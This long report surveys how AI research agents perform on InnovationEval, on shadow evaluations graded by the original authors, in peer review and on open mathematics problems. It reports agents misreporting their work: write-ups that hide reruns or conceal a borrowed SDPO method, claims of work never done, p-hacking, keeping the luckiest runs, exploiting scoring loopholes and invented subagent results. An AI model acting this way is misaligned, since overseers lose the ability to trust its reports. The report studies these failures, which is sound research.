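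### Misleading write-ups

Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some metrics, while Sol's omitted them. Both agents described their mechanisms in detail, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Few individual statements were false, but a reader would have needed the transcripts and training records to discover that the methods were unhelpful, borrowed or both.

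Other research agents have gone further and reported work they never did. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for a follow-up to one of their papers and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) had already described agents that announced success after obvious failures and called their work "the first ever paper" in a field.

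How often agents do this varies widely. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), leading agents refused to p-hack (try many analyses and report the one that looks significant) in one setting, but did it in up to 100% of their analyses in another. Maier (2026) describes a network of AI agents in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, where 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no significant reward hacking in two whole research projects. The goal may explain part of the difference. In InnovationEval, the goal was to score above a baseline, which an agent without a working method could do only by luck or cheating.

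Checking agents' work can help catch false or selective reporting. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a system that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had a verified result. Its claims matched its verified results once the software enforced verification. For statistical analyses, *Inference after coding agents* describes how to replay the agent's work to detect selective reporting and correct the p-value. Replaying a project that used 3,000 GPU-hours would be much more expensive, so companies that use agents for large experiments would need to keep complete records of every run.

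### When the model already knows the idea

If the agents had lacked only the idea, giving it to them should have solved the problem. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but its method came from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" and then left the name out of its write-up. Anyone who saw only the scores could have wrongly concluded that Astra was much more inventive than Sol.

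Neither Astra nor Fable 5.1 matched the original result, and Fable 5 didn't match it even with the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. Fable 5 attempted the task with and without the paper, so the difference between its two results reflects the value of the idea, while the remaining gap to SDPO reflects execution, apart from luck. A published result may be slightly lucky, so even a perfect copy could fall a little short.

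"Execution" here includes experimental judgment as well as implementation. In the simplest form of SDPO, the teacher is always the latest version of the model. Hübotter and colleagues found that this form reached only 36.1% on the programming contests, below GRPO's 41.2%, and eventually broke down. Keeping the teacher fixed, or letting it change slowly, raised the score to around 50%. An agent that tried the simplest form would therefore see it score below the baseline, and would have to decide whether the idea was bad or a detail was missing.

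Fable 5.1 may have faced this choice when it abandoned SDPO after several negative experiments. Human researchers have had trouble with SDPO too. In *STEPS* (2026), a reimplementation of SDPO for mathematics began to deteriorate within 150 to 200 training steps. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that a smaller model learned faster with SDPO than with GRPO at first, then collapsed on chemistry and materials science. Whether the fix works may also depend on the model, since *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that a slowly changing teacher did more harm than a fixed one.

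Agents seem to do better with more established methods. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI reported that Sol post-trained Luna from a brief prompt, identifying training configurations, selecting GPUs and running the post-training script. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent working on competition mathematics kept adjusting the data and settings of an approach that imitates worked examples, and four more runs all scored 0%. When the researchers steered it to GRPO, it completed 150 training steps within the time left. So the agent could run GRPO but hadn't switched to it by itself, whereas with SDPO the agents had trouble even when they knew which method to use.

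Invention is rare in other tests as well. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions to AI research tasks and found only three novel after manual review. None of the three came from the stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When agents departed from standard techniques, they were more often exploiting a loophole in the scoring than using a new approach that worked.

### One successful paper as the standard

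The percentages also depend on how good SDPO is, and its advantage over GRPO is quite uneven. These are the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, after five hours of training in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments:

| Starting model | Chemistry | Physics | Biology | Materials science | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +6.4 | +2.9 | −3.1 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Olmo3-7B-Instruct | +23.3 | +2.8 | −3.0 | +4.1 | −2.9 |

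Across the four sciences, SDPO's average advantage with Qwen3-8B was 1.9 points. *I-SDPO* (2026) compared the two methods with the same starting model and collection of science questions but a different setup, and found an advantage of 9.1 points. An agent that gained one point would have about half of SDPO's gain by the first comparison and a ninth by the second. The ranking can even reverse on other criteria. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that models trained on a series of tasks forgot more with SDPO than with GRPO, whereas Hübotter and colleagues had found a better balance between learning and forgetting with SDPO. The difference between 15% and 2% therefore matters less than both agents' failure to find a method as useful as SDPO.

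A more serious problem is that Epoch AI chose a human method that had succeeded. Many researchers were presumably trying to improve post-training at the time, and the comparison leaves out those who failed. Suppose a capable human team with 3,000 GPU-hours had a 5% chance of matching SDPO. Two teams would both fail about 90% of the time, so two failures by AI agents would be little evidence that the agents were worse. If each team's chance were 50%, both would fail only a quarter of the time. Nobody gave human teams the same budget, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth.

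The human researchers also had advantages that a GPU budget doesn't capture. The SDPO paper has eleven authors, who could discuss the problem and read new work as it appeared, while the agents had no internet access. But Epoch AI had already chosen the problem and provided a strong baseline, so the agents had less work to do.

InnovationEval is good evidence that Sol and Fable 5 couldn't reliably produce an advance like SDPO on demand. It is much weaker evidence about how they compare with an ordinary research team, and it doesn't cover Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out after the tests. Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat the evaluation, and they believe models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Each repetition will need a method that the newest models haven't read about. Some methods are harder to invent than others, so a higher share next time could mean that the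 models are better or that the method was easier to invent.

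## Shadow evaluations: whole research projects graded by the original authors

InnovationEval gave its agents a score to beat, and they raised it by repeating runs and keeping the luckiest result. Many research projects have no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on two projects of this kind. For each, they gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public and had the paper's authors grade the result. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the authors without seeing their paper.

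The agent could not have memorized the findings or looked them up, and it had to decide what evidence would answer the question. The setup also resembles how a company might automate research, by giving an agent a whole project and judging whether the result is useful.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had $3,000 of credit for running the model, separate credit for GPUs, and full access to the web. It had 120 hours to finish, and Kirgis and colleagues later extended the deadline by a day. The agent could delegate parts of the work to subagents (further copies of the model). One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and a review form from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. People also intervened to fix a bug in the scaffold and to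 ask for a more readable final draft.

### The two questions

The first project was about personas, the stable patterns in how a language model behaves. The question was whether researchers can break a persona into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The agent trained copies of a model to show particular traits and subtracted the original weights. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_i$ for those of the copy trained on trait *i*, the difference $d_i = \theta_i - \theta$ is a direction that should strengthen the trait. A mixture of traits is then

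$$\theta + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

For example, setting $a_1 = 1$ for formality and $a_2 = -0.5$ for wordiness should make the model formal but brief. The agent had to find out whether such directions are independent and whether they affect any behaviour it hadn't trained for.

The second project was about models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables. Such a model reads some rows with known answers and predicts the answers for new rows, without further training. Its accuracy can fall without warning if the new rows come from a different population. The agent had to design an alarm for this, using the model's internal signals but not the correct answers for the new rows. The alarm should also ignore harmless changes. For example, a hospital may start seeing older patients for whom the predictions are just as accurate, and an alarm that goes off every time the patients change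 would soon be useless.

### Two clear rejections

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the agent's paper on personas, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the one on tables.

| Criterion | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
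| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The most serious criticism was about experimental judgment, though some was about writing. For personas, the agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) instead of using an established list of personality traits. It measured each trait mostly by counting words from a list associated with that trait. A model trained on formal text will use more formal words, so this measure may show little more than that the training had some effect.

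In the paper on tables, the agent concluded that no alarm can detect a change in the relationship between inputs and answers if the inputs stay the same. This needed no experiments, because an alarm that sees only the inputs has no evidence of such a change. The agent also tried several of the model's internal signals, found that they didn't help, and concluded that none could. Nguyen knew from experience that the signals it tried don't work, but he called the conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy. He said the alarm that the agent recommended instead was an existing method or part of one. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

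The agents did much better at implementation. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely problems expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but none did. The literature reviews also impressed both reviewers, who said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa was interested in one minor result on personas: training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it behave harmfully more broadly.

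### Five ways the projects failed

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report in their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they spent over a hundred hours reading the logs and found five recurring failures.

The agents were poor judges of when they had enough evidence. In the personas project, the agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, having got some positive results from the first method and ignored the other two. In the tables project, the agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours based on small tests, mostly with artificial data. It started with its most ambitious idea each time, so weak tests eliminated the best ideas first.

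The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination. Their own referee never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same problems that the human reviewers later did, such as that six failed signals don't prove that no signal works. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. The referee listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. Deciding which criticism threatens the whole project takes research judgment. The collaborators disagree about why the agents responded this way. Some see a lack of creativity, and others think the agents had become locked into their first conclusions.

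The agents rarely backtracked on anything larger than a single experiment. They reran tests and added checks, but they hardly ever used a fresh subagent to start again without the history of failed attempts. When the alarms for tables failed, the agent wrote a paper arguing that they had to fail. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required a paper and gave no option to report that the project hadn't worked. The personas agent did try one new method during the extra day, in a nine-hour test that failed. Knowing when to abandon a direction is part of research judgment, but agents can also get stuck this way on ordinary programming tasks.

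Poor use of resources is more a failure of general agency, the ability to manage any long job. Both agents could always check how much time and credit they had left, yet both spent less than half of their credit. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learned how long work takes from human writing, and so underestimate how much they can do in an hour.

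The agents also drifted from their instructions, another general failure. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one paid credit for the best of the outside reviewing tools, but only one agent used its credit. The agents had acknowledged the rules early, but lost track of them as the scaffold condensed the growing record of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem in ARC-AGI-3, where the standard scaffold discarded its plans.

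The two general failures would be easier to fix, since ordinary software can enforce a page limit or prevent an early stop. They probably also mattered less, because a nine-page paper with the same hand-picked traits would still have been poor.

The result is surprising because in *TasteVal*, Opus 4.8 needed only slightly more compute than the best experts and matched their final scores. The most likely explanation is that *TasteVal* gave it a score to check. A bad choice there soon produces a low score, whereas the personas agent could count formal words for days without any sign that the measure was circular. Opus 5 lost about half of its compute multiplier when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the metric, which supports this explanation. But the standards also differ, since *TasteVal* compares a model with an expert who has 40 GPU-hours, while a NeurIPS paper usually represents months of work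 by several people.

### Was it the model or the scaffold?

A shadow evaluation tests a model and its scaffold together. A reader who commented on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argued that keeping to a budget, calling in critics and deciding when work is good enough look like properties of the scaffold. Cong Lu, who helped create an earlier research agent called the AI Scientist, similarly objected in a *Nature* news story that the tested system had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive scaffold would easily fix some of its problems. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) carries the story in Chinese translation.

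OpenClaw did have faults. A conflict with Anthropic's models crashed the session 14 times in the project on tables and five times in the one on personas, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. But the project with fewer crashes had the same kinds of failure. Kirgis and colleagues had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after their pilot runs. The model made broad changes based on single examples, much as the research agents did, and none seemed to address the main problems.

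They then repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, at a setting called "ultra" that coordinates several agents. If the agent stopped early, the software restarted it with a new review of its paper. This kept Sol from leaving money unspent, but Sol spent too quickly, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began to test one at scale. The experiments were again too small, and the paper made no new contribution. Sol did find a real dataset in which the population changes, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

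The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw's bugs caused the failures. It can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, because both changed at once, and Codex received nearly all of the same instructions. It also covered only one of the two questions, and the original authors did not publish a score for it. A scaffold built for research might do better, especially if it forced the agent to test several approaches properly before choosing one, though its designers would then be supplying some of the judgment.

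### Graders who had already answered the question

Two projects are a very small sample, and each overall score came from one person's review. The logs are stronger evidence than the scores, because the same mistakes appeared in both projects, in the pilots, and in the repeat.

The reviewers may well have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had spent months on their own answers. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI ideas derived from their own papers and favoured ideas that resembled their own. Africa commented privately in his notes that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper. The reviewers also co-authored the evaluation, and one member of its core team was an author of the original paper on tables.

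The core team's views could have influenced the design too. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who conceived the project, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and Kirgis and colleagues discuss this openly. The team recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and recorded everyone's predictions in advance. The median prediction was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, and one collaborator predicted 95%.

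Bias might explain a score of 2 instead of 3, but it doesn't explain the main criticisms well, because the agents' own AI referee made many of the same ones and had no rival paper to defend. The referee was milder, usually giving a "weak reject" where the human graders gave a clear reject. It also never saw a good paper, so we can't tell whether it recognized bad work or would have rejected any paper.

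### Newer models and a stricter checklist

Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results seem to be public yet. They could not use Fable 5 the first time because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

*Into the Unknown* is the closest test of newer models. Scientists set its 15 follow-up projects. About half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question. GPT-6 Astra, rather than the scientists, grades the results by checking the paper, code and logs against the scientists' conditions, which the agent also sees.

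| Model | Shadow evaluation | Honest papers in *Into the Unknown* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 and 1 out of 6 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One project, no published score | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 11 of 15 |

"Honest" here means passing every item on the integrity checklist. Astra's lead warrants some caution because Astra was also the judge. Even the honest papers failed the scientists' full set of conditions, partly because missing a single condition fails the paper. If an agent met each of 40 independent conditions 95% of the time, only 13% of its papers would meet them all.

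The logs are easier to compare than the scores. The agents in *Into the Unknown* checked their own work too leniently, backtracked too little and reduced the scope of their projects without permission. Agents in the shadow evaluations had much the same faults. In *Into the Unknown*, the faults appeared in other sciences, even though each model ran in a scaffold suited to it, had no time limit and had up to five rounds to review and improve its own submission.

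Opus 4.8's honesty results are harder to explain. It failed the checklist on all 15 papers, but Kirgis and colleagues found no serious misreporting in either of its final papers. They had told the main agent to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result. Without that instruction, some of those results might have ended up in the final papers.

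### Blind peer review as an alternative

In earlier tests of research agents, researchers submitted the agents' papers to conferences without telling reviewers which ones an AI had written, so that the papers would be judged by the same standard as human work, without bias against AI. The best-known test was of the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that produces ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) reports that three of the system's papers were submitted to a 2025 workshop on negative results in machine learning. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as planned.

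That was a notable first, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three average papers were submitted, the workshop would accept at most one about 22% of the time, so the result is consistent with average or somewhat worse work. People also selected the most promising material at each stage, though they didn't edit it. Lu and colleagues reviewed the papers themselves and judged that none met the main conference's standard.

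Acceptance also depends partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review some of the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The disagreement is larger among accepted papers, because most papers are rejected by both committees. If each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100 and only 12 of these are the same, they disagree on 24 papers, and each rejects half of the papers the other accepts. Kirgis and colleagues cite these experiments as a reason to prefer expert authors as graders, but a single author's opinion can be unrepresentative too.

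Blind review is especially weak evidence when nobody knows how many papers a developer submitted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, ten submissions will produce at least one acceptance 65% of the time. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra reported all four of their attempts. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and a conference for AI-written papers accepted the fourth. If they had reported only the acceptance, the system would have seemed much more reliable.

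AI reviewers are cheaper, but they tend to be lenient. Lu and colleagues built one that was about as accurate as human reviewers, averaged over accepted and rejected papers, but it wrongly accepted more papers and wrongly rejected fewer. On papers from 2025, it accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. If five of an agent's 100 papers deserved acceptance, at these rates the AI reviewer would accept about four of the five and 49 of the other 95.

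The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the outside tools used in the shadow evaluations, had the same weakness. It recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human reviewers later rejected, and both agents cited its approval in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which introduces a test called ResearchArena, also concludes that this tool can't be trusted on its own. ResearchArena adds reviewers that examine the material behind each paper as well as the text. Like the shadow evaluations, the paper found that a shortage of compute did not hold the agents back. In a study cited by *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), automated review accepted only 10 of 37 papers by autonomous systems, and people still found fabricated or unsupported claims among the accepted papers.

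### Who chose the question?

The shadow evaluations do not test whether agents can choose a good problem, because the authors supplied questions they already considered worth months of work. Kapoor acknowledged this in the *Nature* story. The agents' good first hypotheses therefore show that Opus 4.8 could suggest ways to approach an important question, but not that it could have found one.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that takes a research area, given in one or two sentences, chooses its own question and carries the work through to a revised paper. AI reviewers considered its five papers good enough or borderline for a workshop but not for a main conference, and rated them low on novelty and generality. Nobody checked these ratings against human decisions. If the reviewers were as lenient as the ones that Lu and colleagues and ResearchArena examined,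 the papers may deserve lower ratings.

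## AI discoveries in mathematics: what solving open problems shows

Lenient reviewers matter much less in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. People or AI models can write a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

AI results on open problems, questions mathematicians have posed but not answered, are unusually reliable evidence of research ability. But people chose those questions, often decades earlier.

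### How many problems fell, and out of how many

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record was four in a year, and the recent pace is about 16 times that rate. Some recent solutions came from AI alone and others from people with heavy AI help. On November 20, for example, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

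A fixed list of open problems is better evidence than a company's announcements because it includes the problems that nobody solved. But it doesn't show how many attempts failed, and AI companies may have tried hardest on the most famous problems.

OpenAI's release of October 6 gives a better idea of the failures. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and the release contained 722 papers on 372 of them, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026). The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. By October 10, 42% had complete Lean proofs, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. OpenAI said almost all the results came from one agent given one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

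In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested models on a fixed set of 68 problems with a fixed budget. Bloom picked the problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open on a website listing questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

| Set of problems | Who attempted them | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
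| 100 most-discussed | Anyone, with or without AI | No limit | 32 resolved in six months |
| About 4,000 posed by OpenAI | Unreleased OpenAI model | Very roughly $100–$1,000 per result | 9% solved or advanced, 6% fully solved |
| 68 selected Erdős problems | GPT-6 Astra | Up to $300 per problem | 3% solved |

The last two differ less in cost per solution than in success rate. If OpenAI's failed attempts cost as much as its successful ones, it spent between $1,700 and $17,000 for each full solution. GPT-6 Astra's 3% success rate amounts to two problems, which cost at most about $10,000 each. That is very little money for an open problem, but both models failed on more than 90% of the problems they tried. OpenAI could publish whichever solutions its model found, whereas a research project usually needs the answer to a particular question.

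### Is AI mainly good at counterexamples?

A counterexample is a case that shows a general claim is false. If AI were solving problems mainly by finding counterexamples, its success might come from searching huge numbers of cases, with little judgment about which approach to take.

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers noticed that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were solved with counterexamples, although AI could also prove difficult statements. He argued that if AI were better than people at every part of mathematics, it would already have produced a flood of results, because it works so fast.

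Many more results came two months later, and most were proofs. Leech and colleagues classify 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The pattern in August probably came from looking at a handful of famous cases.

Gowers points out that the categories are also less clear than they seem. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. This refutes the claim that there are infinitely many exceptions, so one could say that he found a counterexample to that claim. Mathematicians don't usually describe it that way, because the hard part was proving something about every sufficiently large odd number. Some of AI's counterexamples, including its best-known result from the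 spring, also required a long theoretical argument.

### Unit distances: an old tool in an unexpected place

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*.

Rescaling the grid gives more. In a large grid with whole-number coordinates, a typical point has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, including the one 3 steps across and 4 up. Shrinking the grid fivefold turns all these distances into 1 and gives about 6*n* pairs. Starting from a distance of √325 gives each point 24 partners, or about 12*n* pairs. By choosing the distance well as the grid grows, Erdős reached

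$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero, so this is only slightly faster than linear growth. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most mathematicians agreed.

OpenAI (2026) announced that a model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 by constructing arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. With that value, the extra factor $n^{\delta}$ reaches 25 only when *n* is about 10<sup>100</sup>, so a search through small arrangements would hardly have revealed the pattern.

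The idea came from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers. Grid points correspond to Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. How a number factors in this system determines how many grid points lie at a given distance from any one of them. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated systems that have more symmetries and so produce more unit distances. It then used existing theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that they applied to points in a plane.

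OpenAI chose the problem only as part of a collection of Erdős problems for testing a general-purpose model. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a scaffold to search for proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as a straightforward query to a chatbot. After verifying the proof, OpenAI reran its models on the problem to measure how often they succeeded with different amounts of computation.

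Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In that paper, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the Erdős website, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem. He answered "a moderated yes", because the proof showed that number theory has much more to offer in such questions than mathematicians had suspected.

Finding the proof meant trying to disprove a conjecture that mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years. For a person, that choice would suggest unusual judgment or nerve, because the search might take a year and produce nothing. A model can try both to prove and to disprove a conjecture in one afternoon, so its attempt at a disproof is weaker evidence of either quality.

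### Local smoothing: inventing a step

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is about how waves focus. A wave can become extremely concentrated, but the conjecture implies that it can stay that way only briefly. At a randomly chosen moment, the focusing should be much weaker than in the worst case.

The conjecture implies several others, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. The two are connected because mathematicians can break a wave into narrow beams. The wave focuses where the beams overlap, and the Kakeya conjecture limits how much thin tubes pointing in different directions can overlap.

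Mathematicians had already made substantial progress. Guth, Wang and Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension on October 18, 2026, and OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day.

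The key was a new auxiliary equation. Making a problem easier by constructing an object that doesn't appear in it is one of the more creative parts of mathematics, so this is better evidence of invention than tuning a known method would be.

People contributed mainly before and after the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as shepherds, organizing groups of researchers to understand the results. The same release included a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams are leading the effort to explain why it failed. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis was true, and someone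 now has to decide which of their conclusions are worth revisiting.

### Spanning trees: people as editors

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used GPT-6.2 Astra to solve the long-standing problem of finding a minimum spanning tree in linear time without random choices. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of connections that links every point in a network, such as the cables needed to connect a group of towns. Linear time means that the running time is proportional to the number of possible connections. The fastest earlier algorithms either relied on random choices or took slightly more than linear time.

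According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the three wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They had verified, simplified and clarified the work. Their field had posed the question decades earlier.

In 2024, Owen's interviewees expected AI to take over the engineering while people continued to supply the ideas. Nearly the reverse happened here, where the AI had the ideas and people checked and explained them. But the people also knew that the question was worth answering and could recognize a correct answer.

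### Where the ideas come from

Many of the solutions apply known techniques in unexpected places. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his own techniques in two of OpenAI's October solutions. He had used it to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he wrote that the two problems "could not be farther apart" and called the solutions deeply creative.

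*TasteVal* found a similar pattern in machine learning, where most of the better submissions combined published methods and none invented a new one. Such combinations seem to achieve much more in mathematics. A likely reason is that mathematics has a huge stock of proved results, and few people know more than one or two of its fields well. A model that has read nearly everything can find connections that specialists miss. Machine learning is a younger field, and its researchers follow each other's work closely. Its methods are also less reliable to build on than theorems, because a method that works in one setting may fail in another.

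Other October results needed new steps. Hilbert's tenth problem is whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution. A 1970 proof showed that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, but the question remained open for fractions because nobody could find a suitable formula to define the whole numbers among them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model found a proof that doesn't need such a formula. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release.

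The most striking October result was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that a certain function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, only at points whose real part is ½. The model proved that no such point has a real part above 7/8. This means the number of primes below *x* differs from its predicted value by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$, compared with about $x^{1/2}$ under the full hypothesis. The Lean statement is only nine lines long, so it is easy to check that it matches the claim. In the 199-page proof, the model invented a new sieve (a technique for counting primes) and combined two existing methods. The result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than the usual three hours of computing.

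These proofs show that models can find an approach, construct intermediate results and keep a long argument consistent. They show less about how efficiently a model chooses among approaches. OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how many failed approaches preceded most of the others.

### Nobody asked the models for questions

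None of the three main examples tests problem selection. Mathematicians used research judgment to build the list of famous open problems, spending decades deciding which questions were precise, difficult and important enough to include. A model that works through the list relies on those decisions and doesn't have to make its own.

Problem selection also affects the value of the results. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release with the words "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), imagines G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, who sent him pages of unexpected identities. Aaronson's objection is a good one, because mathematicians had asked for solutions to most of these problems by calling them open. But OpenAI's model mostly answered questions that other people had written down, whereas Ramanujan found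 identities that nobody had thought to look for.

Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do many new things with them, which again leaves people (or other models) to decide what to do next. OpenAI similarly wrote in May that it is still people's job to pick important problems, make sense of the results and choose the next questions.

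### Cheap proof attempts and costly experiments

Mathematics also doesn't test whether a model can draw conclusions from noisy and expensive evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success:

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

Lean rejects the failures, so the model needs persistence more than it needs to know which attempt will work.

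A bad idea can pass an experiment by chance. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 ideas for training a model are good, and that a good idea passes an experiment 80% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. About 8 good ideas and 50 bad ones will pass. Retesting these, and then retesting the ones that pass again, would leave about 5 good ideas and almost no bad ones, and would require only about 7% more experiments.

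An agent can therefore manage random noise by repeating experiments that gave promising results. The larger obstacle is the cost of the first 1,000 experiments. A company can afford them at a few hundred dollars each, but not if each is a large training run costing millions. Repetition also doesn't help with a consistent mistake, such as GPT-6 Astra setting the output limit too low in Epoch AI's pilot experiment.

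### Will AI research follow mathematics?

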